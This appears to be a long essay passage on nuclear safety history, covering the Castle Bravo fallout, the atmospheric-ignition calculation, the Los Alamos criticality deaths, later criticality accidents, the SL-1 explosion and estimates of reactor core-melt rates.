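Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield. They point to Castle Union, a 6.9-megaton test that April, whose cloud was 45 miles across and still growing ten minutes after the explosion. They consider this not very different from Bravo, but Bravo's cloud was 75 miles across at the same point, covering nearly three times the area. In the reconstruction they consider most accurate, the inhabited atolls lay at the extreme edge of the fallout, where a narrower cloud could have made a large difference. If the dose were proportional to the yield, 6 megatons would have given the people on Rongelap Island about 52 roentgens, below the usual threshold for radiation sickness. The unexpected yield may therefore explain much of the acute illness, though not the contamination.

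Other tests in the series suggest that a bomb's position and the day's winds can affect fallout more than its yield does. Castle Yankee yielded 13.5 megatons, 90 per cent of Bravo's yield, but gave Rongelap less than 1 per cent of Bravo's dose. It stood on a barge in the lagoon, where an explosion lifts less coral. Castle Koon, on land, yielded only 0.11 megatons but gave Rongelap more than three times Yankee's dose. Bravo stood on the reef because its measuring instruments needed long vacuum pipes fixed to solid ground, so part of the danger came from the need to learn as much as possible from a first trial.

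The cloud's extra width, about 40 miles on each side, was enough by itself to use up Rongelap's 40-mile margin. Many accounts, including Wellerstein's in 2014, say that the wind changed, but Kunkle and Ristvet found that the important high-altitude winds differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, within the normal error. Over 110 miles, 10 degrees shifts a plume by about 19 miles, less than half the margin.

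Firing the bomb a day or two earlier might have helped a little, because the winds were somewhat better on 27 and 28 February. The bomb was ready by then, but Clarkson's orders forbade a test before 1 March. Waiting longer would probably not have helped, since 1 March was one of the two best days of the month according to the task force's charts. Evacuating Rongelap beforehand, as the navy had done in 1946, would have spared its people the direct exposure whatever the yield or the wind.

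The evacuation afterwards was slow because of a series of small failures. An automatic radiation meter on Rongerik went off its scale at 2.50 p.m. on the day of the test. The servicemen there had no training in reading it, and an aircraft that was supposed to be nearby reported clean air, but it had changed its route and never passed Rongerik. That evening the commanders asked for two survey flights, but both messages sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by 9 p.m. the commanders had enough information to work out that Rongelap would need to be evacuated. They gave the order at about 1.40 p.m. the next day, and a destroyer began taking people off at sunrise on 3 March.

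The decay of fallout allows a rough estimate of how much the delay added to the dose. The dose rate from fresh fallout falls approximately as *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. In Rongelap village, it was 1.4 roentgens an hour 36 hours after the explosion. If all the fallout had arrived at five hours, the formula gives a total of about 140 roentgens by the time people left, close to the task force's estimate of 130. Leaving a day earlier would have avoided about a fifth of the dose, or about a third if the fallout instead came down steadily over 12 hours. In either case, most of the dose came too early for any ship to prevent it.

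### The calculation that the atmosphere would not burn

In 1942, before the first atomic bomb was built, the physicist Edward Teller raised the far worse possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. He and his colleagues concluded that it could not. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946), a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, sets out the argument.

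Fusion between nitrogen nuclei would heat the air, but the hot air would also lose energy as radiation, so the reaction could spread only if the heating outpaced the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that it reacts about as easily as it could. Even under that assumption, the loss was always larger than the heating. The ratio of loss to heating fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, at a temperature of roughly a hundred billion degrees, far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce in a large volume of air. The report still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

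The philosopher Toby Ord compares this calculation with the Bravo prediction in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. The physicists got one major thermonuclear calculation right and the other wrong. Ord concludes that calculations from this community of experts were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he does not infer that the atmosphere had a one in two chance of igniting.

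An earlier paper that Ord wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable* (2010), gives the reasoning in general form and uses Bravo as an example of an incomplete model. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose that, according to an argument, the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the total chance of catastrophe is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

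The two calculations are not fully comparable, because the scientists handled uncertainty in opposite ways. For nitrogen, the physicists assumed the most dangerous reaction rate they could justify, while for lithium-7 the bomb designers made the least dangerous assumption, that it would not react at all. The 15-megaton upper limit on the yield was more cautious, like the work on the atmosphere, and the actual yield did not exceed it. There was no comparable limit for the fallout. When Kunkle and Ristvet redrew the forecast zone to allow for the cloud's full width, Rongelap fell inside it.

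## Experiments by hand at the edge of a chain reaction

The physicists who measured critical masses at Los Alamos in the 1940s could add a little material at a time and stop whenever they liked, whereas a hydrogen bomb test commits its designers to the whole explosion at once. Two of the physicists still died, after accidents nine months apart with the same ball of plutonium.

### What the experiments measured

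When the laboratory opened in April 1943, nobody had measured how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits, so calculations of the critical mass were very uncertain. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, describe how the physicists found it by experiment. They placed a neutron source in or near the metal and counted the neutrons that came out. Below the critical point, each source neutron still produces some extra ones. The total grows by a factor

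M = 1 / (1 − *k*),

which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The physicists added metal or a neutron reflector, measured M again and plotted 1/M against the amount of material. The line falls to zero at the critical point, so they could extend it and predict where that point lay.

Measurements made far from critical predict the critical mass poorly. Hutchinson and colleagues calculate a critical mass of 50.8 kilograms from the wartime readings on the two largest bare uranium spheres, compared with a modern value of 46.4 kilograms. Readings on smaller spheres give widely scattered answers. The most useful measurements were therefore the ones closest to critical, where a mistake was most dangerous.

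Experience with plutonium was also very recent. Physicists first measured M in plutonium in the spring of 1945, using a ball that probably weighed about 100 grams, and got 1.2. By August they were handling a 6.2-kilogram bomb core made of two nickel-coated hemispheres. The core was safe on its own and became critical only when surrounded by enough reflecting material.

In a short history reprinted by Schlesser in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Hugh Paxton, who later worked on these experiments, blames wartime urgency for the decision to do them by hand. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite the pressure of the war, and add that nobody could accurately calculate the critical point of such complicated arrangements. But both fatal accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, the first six days later and the second the following May. The calculations remained difficult after the war,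 but that was a reason to conduct the experiments from further away.

Los Alamos also had a safer method by then. For some experiments with uranium hydride, a machine lifted the lower half of the assembly into the upper half, and an automatic system shut the reaction down if the neutron count passed a set level. People still stood in the room but did not have to hold the parts.

### Two excursions before the first death

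The laboratory had two warnings in 1945. The first came from the Dragon, an apparatus that dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a larger stack of the same material, so that together they were prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second. It was named after Richard Feynman's comparison of the procedure to tickling a dragon's tail. A typical burst produced about 10¹¹ fissions, and the team was making the bursts steadily larger. On 11 February, one burst produced 6 × 10¹⁵ fissions, which blistered the hydride and made it swell. Nobody received any radiation.

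On 6 June another team stacked 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in a plastic box and let water rise around it. The box leaked, and the uranium went critical before the water covered it. The apparatus had no emergency shutdown, and the valves for filling and draining the tank were 15 feet apart. In the five or ten seconds before the reaction stopped, the uranium underwent at least 3 × 10¹⁶ fissions, more than in either of the fatal accidents. Two people received roughly 0.6 gray each and a third much less, all below the level at which radiation sickness begins. The uranium was back in use three days later.

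According to Hutchinson and colleagues, the laboratory did not regard either event as a criticality accident at the time. Both were small early failures of the kind that the theory of learning from use predicts, and both came less than seven months before the first fatal accident. People still went on building assemblies by hand, perhaps because nobody had been badly hurt.

### Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

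Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around the plutonium core to reflect neutrons back into it. The only other person in the building was an army guard who had no part in the experiment. As Daghlian moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He began to pull his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the stack.

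That brick made up less than 2 per cent of the 236 kilograms of reflector, but it made the assembly prompt critical. Daghlian pushed it off and took the stack apart. The burst of about 10¹⁶ fissions released less energy than it takes to boil a litre of water. He received an estimated 5.1 sieverts and died 28 days later. The guard received about 0.5 sieverts.

On 2 October the laboratory repeated the excursion to work out what dose Daghlian had received. This time *k* rose to about 60 cents above critical, 40 cents short of prompt critical.

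### Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist, took over the critical assemblies group in late 1945. In May 1946 he was about to leave for the bomb tests at Bikini and then a post in Chicago. According to Canada's History's *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*, he was instructing his replacement, Alvin Graves, who later helped approve the Castle Bravo shot. Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, concludes from witnesses' accounts that Graves had asked to see how the work was done and that Slotin added the demonstration to other activities with little planning.

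The core sat in a hollow hemisphere of beryllium, another good reflector. Slotin held a matching hemisphere over it, with his left thumb through a hole in the top. One edge of the upper shell rested on the lower shell and the opposite edge on the tip of a screwdriver. Spacers could have kept the shells apart, but he had just taken one out. At about 3.20 p.m. the screwdriver slipped and the upper shell dropped. People in the room saw a blue glow and felt a wave of heat.

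Slotin threw the shell off, probably in less than half a second. The accident produced about 3 × 10¹⁵ fissions, a third as many as Daghlian's, but Slotin was bending over the core with his hand on the reflector, and later estimates put his dose at about 21 sieverts, four times Daghlian's. The seven other people in the room received about 3.6, 2.5, 1.6, 1.1, 0.65, 0.47 and 0.37 sieverts.

Philip Morrison, a physicist and friend of Slotin's, described what followed in letters published in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin had sore hands and some nausea at first, and his condition seemed fairly good until about the fourth day, when his stomach and intestines stopped working. His white blood cells almost disappeared. He died on 30 May, in the bed where Daghlian had died. Morrison first estimated Slotin's average dose at about 800 roentgens, less than half the later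 figure, and his estimates for the others were also low.

Patrick Cleary, the guard, remembered the slip differently. He said Slotin was prying the shells apart to remove a spacer when the lower shell tilted and all the spacers fell out. Cleary also said he had not known what the sphere was, so he is not the best witness to the details. In both versions, the shells fell together under their own weight. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin* mistakenly describes the screwdriver as separating two halves of the core. The plutonium was already in one piece, and the screwdriver was holding up the reflector.

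Slotin knew the danger as well as anyone. By a much-repeated account, the physicist Enrico Fermi had told him he would be dead within a year if he kept working this way. In his letter, Morrison called the fatal demonstration the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment", which suggests that this was how the group normally worked, even after Daghlian's death. I think the group's habits mattered more than Slotin's own boldness, because the laboratory had nine months to forbid the method.

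### Why there was no margin

With plutonium, an increase in *k* of only about 0.002 takes a core from critical to prompt critical, and no one can adjust a gap with a screwdriver finely enough to control so small a change. Calculations for this core suggest that the falling shell took it about 10 cents beyond prompt critical, a further increase of 0.0002.

The speed of the reaction follows from the formula for T given earlier, with only the excess above prompt critical in the denominator. In bare metal, a neutron lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second before it causes another fission, so

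T ≈ 10⁻⁸ / 0.0002 = 0.00005 seconds.

A reflector lengthens T, because some neutrons travel out and back before they cause a fission. But even if it made T a hundred times longer, the power would still multiply by *e* about 40 times in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react. The expanding metal ends the first burst long before the person could react.

After the first burst, the power settles at a lower level and the reaction continues until someone separates the parts. Neither Slotin nor Daghlian could have reacted in time to avoid the burst, but separating the parts quickly can shorten the lower-power stage. Slotin probably reduced the doses of everyone in the room by doing so, although Morrison wrote in June 1946 that nobody was quite sure what had stopped the reaction. Daghlian's stack may have stayed together for several seconds, which would explain why it produced more fissions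 than Slotin's assembly.

Daghlian and Slotin both held the last piece of reflector above the core, relying only on a strong, steady grip. This was more dangerous than moving it from below, because a slip would add the piece to the assembly. The hydride machine raised its lower half, so a part that came loose would tend to fall away from the rest.

### What happened to the core

The core, which the scientists nicknamed Rufus, became famous as the "demon core". The United States apparently did not use it in the Bikini bomb tests in the summer of 1946, though many accounts say it did. Wellerstein found a letter that the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wrote within days of Slotin's accident. Bradbury confirmed that the core had been getting its "final check" for the Bikini series, but he now planned to send only two other cores at first and to keep this one, if it was needed at all,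 for the last test, which never took place.

The letter shows only what Bradbury intended. Glenn McDuff, a retired Los Alamos scientist who was studying the fate of the first eight cores, told Wellerstein that the laboratory had melted this one down and put the plutonium into another core. He knew of no special reason for this; the laboratory was constantly altering its cores. Nothing was wrong with the core itself, and any other core of the same size and shape would have behaved the same way.

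### Later deaths at experimental assemblies

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos began running its critical experiments by remote control. Elsewhere, people continued to die at experimental assemblies for another half century. The table leaves out SL-1, which was a working prototype.

| Place and date | How the assembly went critical | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vinca, Yugoslavia, October 1958 | Staff raised the heavy water too far because two overloaded detectors showed a steady reading | 1 |
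| Chelyabinsk-70, Soviet Union, April 1968 | Two specialists lowered a heavy reflector onto the core | 2 |
| Kurchatov Institute, Moscow, May 1971 | Rapid draining bent a base plate, and the fuel rods fanned out into a more reactive arrangement | 2 |
| Buenos Aires, Argentina, September 1983 | An operator rearranged fuel without draining the tank first | 1 |
| Sarov, Russia, June 1997 | A copper shell fell onto the core | 1 |

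The accident at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, closely resembled Slotin's. On a Friday evening, two specialists decided to repeat that day's experiment with a plastic ball added in the hollow centre of the uranium core. The senior man lowered the upper half of a uranium reflector with a hoist while his colleague guided it with both hands. They had left the lower half too high after the earlier experiment, and the senior man had underestimated the effect of the plastic.

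The reflector was descending at 100 millimetres a second, which raised the reactivity by about 40 dollars a second. At that rate, going from critical to prompt critical takes a fortieth of a second, or 2.5 millimetres of movement. An automatic system dropped the lower half of the reflector and stopped the reaction, but both men had already received fatal doses. The junior specialist died after three days and the senior one after 54.

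Investigators blamed overconfidence and haste. The men had switched off the instrument that would have warned them of the rising neutron count, nobody was in the control room, and both had theatre tickets for that evening. The hoist was also at fault. The laboratory's machine could close an assembly from a distance, but nobody could lower the upper reflector by remote control, so people still had to stand nearby for one of the most dangerous steps.

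The same weakness remained 29 years later at Sarov, another weapons laboratory. Klein (1998), in *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16*, names the victim as A. N. Zakharov, who had 20 years' experience of such work. He was rebuilding an assembly that had worked safely in 1972, but he miscopied the outer diameter of its copper reflector from the old logbook as 265 millimetres instead of 205, so the lower half he built was much closer to critical than he thought. A piece of the upper reflector then slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto it.

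The IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001) reports that the first pulse was so short that the automatic shutdown lowered the assembly too late to protect Zakharov. The shutdown also failed to stop the reaction, which continued for six and a half days until a team dismantled the assembly with remotely operated equipment. Zakharov had walked out, closed the doors and told his colleagues he expected to die. His average dose was about 14 gray from neutrons alone, with more than a hundred times as much to his hands, and he died after 66 hours.

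The building had thick concrete walls, and operators made the final approach to critical by remote control. The rules also required a supervisor in the hall, but Zakharov was working alone. A supervisor might have caught the copying error, though he could equally have become a second casualty. The IAEA judged that written rules could not reliably prevent such breaches and recommended automating the work where feasible.

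Remote operation did not stop excursions at Los Alamos either. In February 1957 a bare uranium assembly called Lady Godiva produced 1.2 × 10¹⁷ fissions, about 40 times as many as Slotin's accident, and the burst warped and oxidised the metal. The operators were a quarter of a mile away and received no significant dose. The spreading of radiation alone would reduce the dose at that distance to less than a five-hundred-thousandth of the dose at half a metre, even without absorption by the air. Paxton recalls in a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues that the operator cried "a disaster!" at the first of these bursts, and that each proved harmless.

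The people who died were mostly skilled. Slotin led his group, Zakharov had done several hundred such experiments, and the operator in Buenos Aires had 14 years' experience. Few beginners did this work, so these cases don't show that experience made it more dangerous. But Slotin, the Chelyabinsk pair and Zakharov were all repeating something familiar when their accidents happened, and two of the three accidents involved a small change or error whose effect nobody had measured.

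## Prototype reactors and the SL-1 explosion

On 3 January 1961, three men were reassembling SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, after maintenance. The reactor was shut down, and the job was a familiar one, as it had been for the specialists at Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov. One of the men lifted a single control rod about 20 inches by hand, and the reactor exploded, killing all three.

### One rod that could start the reactor

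The US Army wanted small reactors to replace the diesel generators at remote radar stations. The encyclopedia article *SL-1* lists the army's requirements, which included parts that aircraft could carry, foundations suited to Arctic permafrost and enough fuel for three years. Argonne National Laboratory built the prototype at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho, where it first went critical in August 1958. At full power it produced 3 megawatts of heat and 200 kilowatts of electricity. In February 1959 the company Combustion Engineering took over and ran it with military crews.

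Tardiff (1962) explains in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* that two of the army's requirements made the central control rod dangerous. One was that the reactor run for three years without refuelling, which meant it needed a large surplus of uranium at the start. The fuel alone would have raised *k* to about 15 per cent above its critical value. Strips of boron welded to the fuel assemblies absorbed most of the surplus neutrons, and the designers expected the boron to burn away as the uranium did. The cadmium control rods offset the remaining 3 per cent or so.

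The reactor also had to be small and light. Its core had room for 59 fuel assemblies and nine control rods, but Argonne found that 40 assemblies and five rods were enough. Neutrons are most plentiful in the middle of a core, and in a small core a rod there controls a large share of them. Lifting the central rod could start a chain reaction even with the other four fully inserted.

The most reliable figures for the rod come from the *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) by General Electric, which took the wrecked reactor apart.

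| Height of the central rod above its resting position | Significance |
|---|---|
| 4 inches | Limit in the crew's instructions |
| 16.7 inches | Reactor critical |
| 17.6 inches | Reactor prompt critical |
| 20 inches, give or take half an inch | Where investigators found the rod jammed |

At 20 inches, *k* was about 2.4 per cent above critical, or 3.4 dollars. The two critical heights are estimates, because nobody had measured them since a change to the core in November 1960. Tardiff, writing before the analysis was complete, estimated the critical height at 14 to 16 inches.

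### Warnings from the core and the rods

Inspectors noticed in August 1959 that the boron strips were bending away from the fuel. A year later, the strips had wedged the assemblies so tightly that staff needed great force to pull out one near the centre. Some strips had also corroded, and one assembly had lost both its strips. As boron disappeared, the reactor gained reactivity faster than its designers had predicted. The central rod's critical height fell from 19.2 inches early in the core's life to 14.3 inches by September 1960.

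In November engineers added cadmium to the core to make up for the lost boron. General Electric estimated that this raised the critical height again to 16.7 inches. A formal review of the problem recommended ending the fuel inspections and continuing to run the reactor, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961). The day after the explosion, the commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, appointed a board to investigate.

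The control rods had also been sticking. Tardiff reports that 84 of about 4,300 rod movements went wrong, and that 33 of those faults came in November and December 1960, the last two months of more than two years of operation. In 46 cases, a rod failed to drop freely during a shutdown and a motor had to help it down or drive it in. The crews were used to these faults and formally reported very few of them.

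The Atomic Energy Commission's board concluded that a prudent operator would not have kept the reactor running in this condition without a thorough review. It placed the immediate responsibility on Combustion Engineering but said the commission's own managers might share it, since people in both organisations knew about the defects. Inspectors had visited often, but most of their formal inspections dealt with radiation protection and industrial safety, and the teams included no reactor engineers. As with the RBMK reactors before Chernobyl, people knew about earlier, smaller failures and kept the reactor running.

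### The explosion

The operators had shut SL-1 down for maintenance on 23 December. By the afternoon of 3 January, the day staff had finished placing more than 40 thin wires in the core to map the neutron flux. The evening crew, John Byrnes, Richard Legg and Richard McKinley, had to lower the water to its normal level, refit the plugs in the reactor lid and reconnect the control rods to their drives.

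To reconnect a rod, an operator had to lift it by hand twice. He first raised it a few inches so that a clamp could hold it, fitted a nut and washer to the top, and then lifted it again to free the clamp. The instructors had told every operator not to lift it above 4 inches, but the operator had to judge the height by eye, and no mechanical stop limited the lift. The written procedure contained no warning about the central rod. Nobody was in the control room, and most of the instruments that recorded the reactor's behaviour were off, as the rules allowed.

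At 9.01 p.m. the central rod rose past its critical height. With *k* 2.4 per cent above critical, of which the delayed neutrons accounted for about 0.7, the formula used for the Los Alamos accidents gives

T = 0.000061 / (0.024 − 0.007) ≈ 0.0036 seconds.

After allowing for the uncertainty in the rod's effect and for the expansion of the fuel, General Electric estimated that the reactor's power grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 4 milliseconds or so. If the power started at a few hundred watts, as the company assumed, it reached its peak of about 19,000 megawatts in less than a tenth of a second. That was more than 6,000 times the reactor's intended output.

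The burst released about 130 megajoules, as much energy as SL-1 normally produced in 43 seconds at full power. The new wires made this figure unusually reliable. They contained cobalt, which becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and they had never been in a running reactor, so all their radioactivity came from the accident. Tardiff's earlier estimate of 300 megajoules is more than twice as high.

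Heat built up inside the fuel plates faster than it could escape. In the hottest plates, the uranium alloy reached its vaporisation temperature while the outer surface was still solid. Parts of the plates then burst apart, and the water around them flashed into steam at a pressure of about 500 pounds per square inch.

The steam drove the seven feet of water above the core upwards in one piece. Because the crew had already lowered the water, it had a gap of about 2.75 feet in which to gather speed before it hit the lid. General Electric calculated that it crossed the gap in about 34 milliseconds. With steady acceleration from rest, its final speed was

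*v* = 2 × 2.75 / 0.034 ≈ 160 feet per second,

or about 110 miles an hour. Water hardly compresses, so when it struck the lid the pressure jumped to around 10,000 pounds per square inch, some 20 times that of the steam behind it. Engineers call this effect water hammer.

The impact shot the heavy plugs out of the lid and drove the whole vessel upward. About 2.9 tonnes of water had struck a vessel that weighed about 13 tonnes with its contents, so together they started upward at about 29 feet per second. Breaking the attached pipes slowed the vessel only slightly. It rose about nine feet and fell back almost exactly into place. The whole sequence, from the first movement of the rod, took between two and four seconds. Investigators began to suspect that the vessel had jumped when they saw blocks of its insulation on the floor above, and they confirmed it with a trial lift ten months after the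 accident.

Two of the three crew members were standing on top of the reactor when it exploded. Two died at once, and the third died of a head injury about two hours later. Radiation near the lid was 500 to 1,000 roentgens an hour, enough to deliver a potentially fatal dose within an hour. Managers allowed a photographer 30 seconds inside to help recover the last body.

### Why someone lifted the rod so far

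General Electric ruled out explanations that did not involve someone moving the rod by hand. Explosives experts from the Stanford Research Institute examined the core and found that no chemical charge had lifted the rod. A hydrogen explosion under the lid would also have thrown up the other loose plugs and their rods, but those four rods were still fully inserted when the vessel reached its peak pressure.

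The company then built a mock-up and timed several people as they pulled a rod from its critical height to 20 inches. Pulling as hard as possible took about 50 milliseconds, and a casual but complete lift took 75. In computer simulations, a steady 125-millisecond lift matched the accident best. Even a casual lift would have carried the rod past 21 inches by the time the power peaked. These tests are evidence against some later accounts, which say that the operator pulled the rod out as fast as he could.

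Two kinds of interrupted lift also fitted the evidence. In one, the operator pulled sharply and let go early, so the rod coasted to about 20 inches and began to fall back. In the other, he pulled hard and immediately tried to stop, perhaps because he realised he was lifting the rod too far. The burst was too fast for him to have reacted to it.

The Atomic Energy Commission's board favored the explanation that the rod had stuck and then suddenly come free while someone was pulling hard on it. The swelling between the fuel assemblies makes this plausible, since the bowed boron strips could have narrowed the channels in which the rods moved. One senior operator believed that they had. He had been able to fit a dummy rod into another channel only after several inches were cut from its blade.

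There is evidence against a stuck rod, however. Witnesses said that the central rod had never given trouble, although the records show at least one recent shutdown in which it did not drop freely. Most witnesses blamed the sticking on seals in the drive machinery, which would not explain a rod jamming in its channel during a lift by hand. The board said only that its hypothesis was "less implausible" than the others, and warned that the cause might never be known.

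Ignorance of the danger is a weaker explanation. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, reports that investigators asked other crewmen whether they knew that removing the central rod would make the reactor critical. They answered "Of course!" and said they had often talked about pulling it out if the Russians attacked their radar station. Their answer doesn't prove that the three men who died knew this, or that they knew how little farther the rod had to move after the reactor became critical to make it explode.

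There were also rumours that the accident was suicide or murder. The board found nothing to support sabotage, and General Electric did not guess at a motive. A man who wanted to destroy the reactor would probably have pulled with all his strength, but the measurements fit such a pull poorly. A badly judged lift, with or without a stuck rod, seems more likely than a deliberate act, but the evidence is not conclusive.

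The reactor's design mattered more than the motive for lifting the rod. The board said that a mechanical limit on the height or speed of the lift would have prevented the accident it considered. Such a limit would have worked equally well against a careless pull. Designers later adopted the rule that no single rod should be able to make a reactor critical. They had reason to consider it earlier, because Argonne itself had a power burst in 1952 when staff lifted the central rod from a water-filled core.

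### What the BORAX test had and had not revealed

In 1954, operators at the same Idaho station deliberately blew up BORAX-I, another small water-cooled reactor with aluminium fuel plates, by rapidly ejecting its central control rod. SL-1's design started from BORAX-III, a later reactor in the same series.

The two bursts were similar in energy and peak power. BORAX-I released 135 megajoules and SL-1 about 130, and both peaked at about 19,000 megawatts. The BORAX team had underestimated the energy, which did no harm because the site was remote, but they had predicted the speed of the burst fairly well. They expected the power to multiply by *e* every 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds and measured 2.6.

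BORAX-I had clearly shown that standing over such a reactor while its central rod came out was deadly. It gave much less warning of the water hammer, because its tank was largely open at the top, whereas SL-1 had a heavy, tightly bolted lid with a gap beneath it. General Electric described the extreme impact pressure as a new and unexpected effect, and judged that the worst damage would not have happened in an open vessel. Less than 1 per cent of the energy went into moving the vessel and everything else the explosion displaced.

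Even a full-scale destructive test can therefore miss a danger if the finished machine differs from the one tested. The Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground later reproduced much of the damage by setting off explosives in a quarter-scale model of the vessel, this time with its lid on. Somebody could have run that experiment before 1961, but only if they had thought to ask how the lid would change the effects of an explosion.

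### Other early reactor accidents

SL-1 was the first reactor accident in the United States to kill anyone, but fuel had already melted in several other early reactors. The table lists the best-known cases up to 1969. All involved prototype or research reactors except Windscale, a military plant that made plutonium.

| Reactor and date | Cause | Damage | Release | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
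| NRX, Canada, December 1952 | Operator errors and failed safety circuits, with cooling reduced for experiments | Core ruined | About 10,000 curies washed into the basement | None |
| EBR-I, Idaho, November 1955 | Wrong shutdown method during a test without normal cooling | Much of the core melted | Slight | None |
| Windscale, England, October 1957 | Fuel overheated while staff were heating the graphite to release stored energy | Fire in the core; reactor never restarted | Radioactive iodine and other material over the countryside | No early deaths; some later cancers likely |
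| Vinca, Yugoslavia, October 1958 | Overloaded detectors hid a rising chain reaction | None | None | One dead, five with severe radiation sickness |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, California, July 1959 | Leaked pump fluid clogged the cooling channels | 13 of 43 fuel elements partly melted | Radioactive gas; amount disputed | None known |
| Westinghouse Testing Reactor, Pennsylvania, April 1960 | Probably a defective fuel element, with cooling reduced for a test | One element melted | Mainly into the cooling system | None |
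| Fermi 1, Michigan, October 1966 | A loose metal plate blocked the coolant | Two fuel assemblies partly melted | Almost none outside the plant | None |
| Lucens, Switzerland, January 1969 | Corrosion blocked a cooling channel | Fuel melted and a pressure tube burst; reactor wrecked | Almost all stayed in its rock cavern | None |

SL-1 and Vinca were the two accidents that killed people within hours or weeks. In both, the victims were right beside the core with little or no shielding, and at Vinca the fuel was undamaged. In the accidents where fuel melted behind shielding, nobody died at the time, and most of the reactors ran again.

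The speed of a burst also mattered more than its total energy. The NRX accident released about 4,000 megajoules, 30 times as much as SL-1, but over about a minute. The accident began when a series of errors and faults left the reactor about 60 cents above critical, well short of prompt critical. A slow-moving control rod might have held the power at a tolerable level, but the cooling water began to boil in channels where the experimenters had reduced the flow. Water absorbed neutrons in this reactor, as it did at Chernobyl, so boiling added another 20 cents of reactivity. The power climbed to between 60 and 90 megawatts before the operators stopped the reaction by draining the heavy water from the tank. They had the reactor running again in little more than a year.

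At EBR-I, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid metal, the staff interrupted the cooling to study how the reactor would respond. When the power rose, the operator used a slow set of control rods instead of the fast ones. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a government list, gives the cause as "Incorrect scram used" (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

The accident at the Westinghouse Testing Reactor, 20 miles from Pittsburgh, also began with a test that reduced cooling. The owners had run the reactor at up to 45 megawatts and wanted to reach 60, so they were looking for the point at which the water would start to boil. On 3 April 1960 they cut the water flow to about a third of its usual rate and began to raise the power. Then the power fell by more than half in about two minutes, for no apparent reason. The operators pulled out control rods to bring it back up.

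Tardiff reports that a fuel element had probably already failed by then, and that steam in its blocked channels had caused the drop. The operators tried to correct the drop as if it were only a loss of output, which made the damage worse. Radiation alarms sounded within minutes, and the operators shut the reactor down. Nobody received an excessive dose. An element without defects should have survived those conditions, but the melted one may have had a gap more than half an inch across in the bond between its fuel and its metal casing. Inspectors re-examined about 100 unused elements from the same batch and found dozens of defects.

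At the Sodium Reactor Experiment, near Los Angeles, staff likewise kept restarting a reactor that was giving strange readings. The reactor first supplied electricity to the public grid in July 1957, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Two years later, it ran on and off for about two weeks with its cooling channels partly blocked. Thirteen fuel elements were damaged, according to Wikipedia's *Sodium Reactor Experiment*. How much radioactivity escaped is still disputed. The nuclear physicist Thomas Cochran, who reviewed the accident for a public workshop half a century later, says in *Sodium Reactor Experiment Fuel Meltdown* (2009) that the speakers had not received all the documents and that he doubted anyone had read them all.

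The plate that came loose and caused the melting at Fermi 1 was a safety feature. The builders had added it late in construction to help spread out any fuel that melted.

### How often reactor cores have melted

Published counts of core damage depend on which reactors they include. The usual unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
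|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents at commercial power reactors | 5 | About 3,000 |
| Core melts, including experimental reactors | 10 | 1,900 |
| Core damage at power-producing reactors, including early prototypes | 11 | 1,309 |

The first row is based on physicist M. V. Ramana's count in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. He found severe accidents at five commercial reactors in nearly 15,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami disabled them all. Counting Fukushima as one event gives one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. With so few cases, the true rate is very uncertain. Even if the five accidents had been independent, they would be consistent with any rate from one per 1,300 to one per 9,000 reactor-years.

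The second row comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*. It argues that the average overstates the present risk because most of the ten melts happened in the industry's early years, many at experimental research reactors, and designers, operators and regulators have learned from them. The third row comes from a newspaper report that Fuller Treacy Money reprinted as *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*. Its 11 accidents include the Sodium Reactor Experiment and Fermi 1. All three rates are well above the American regulator's goal of no more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

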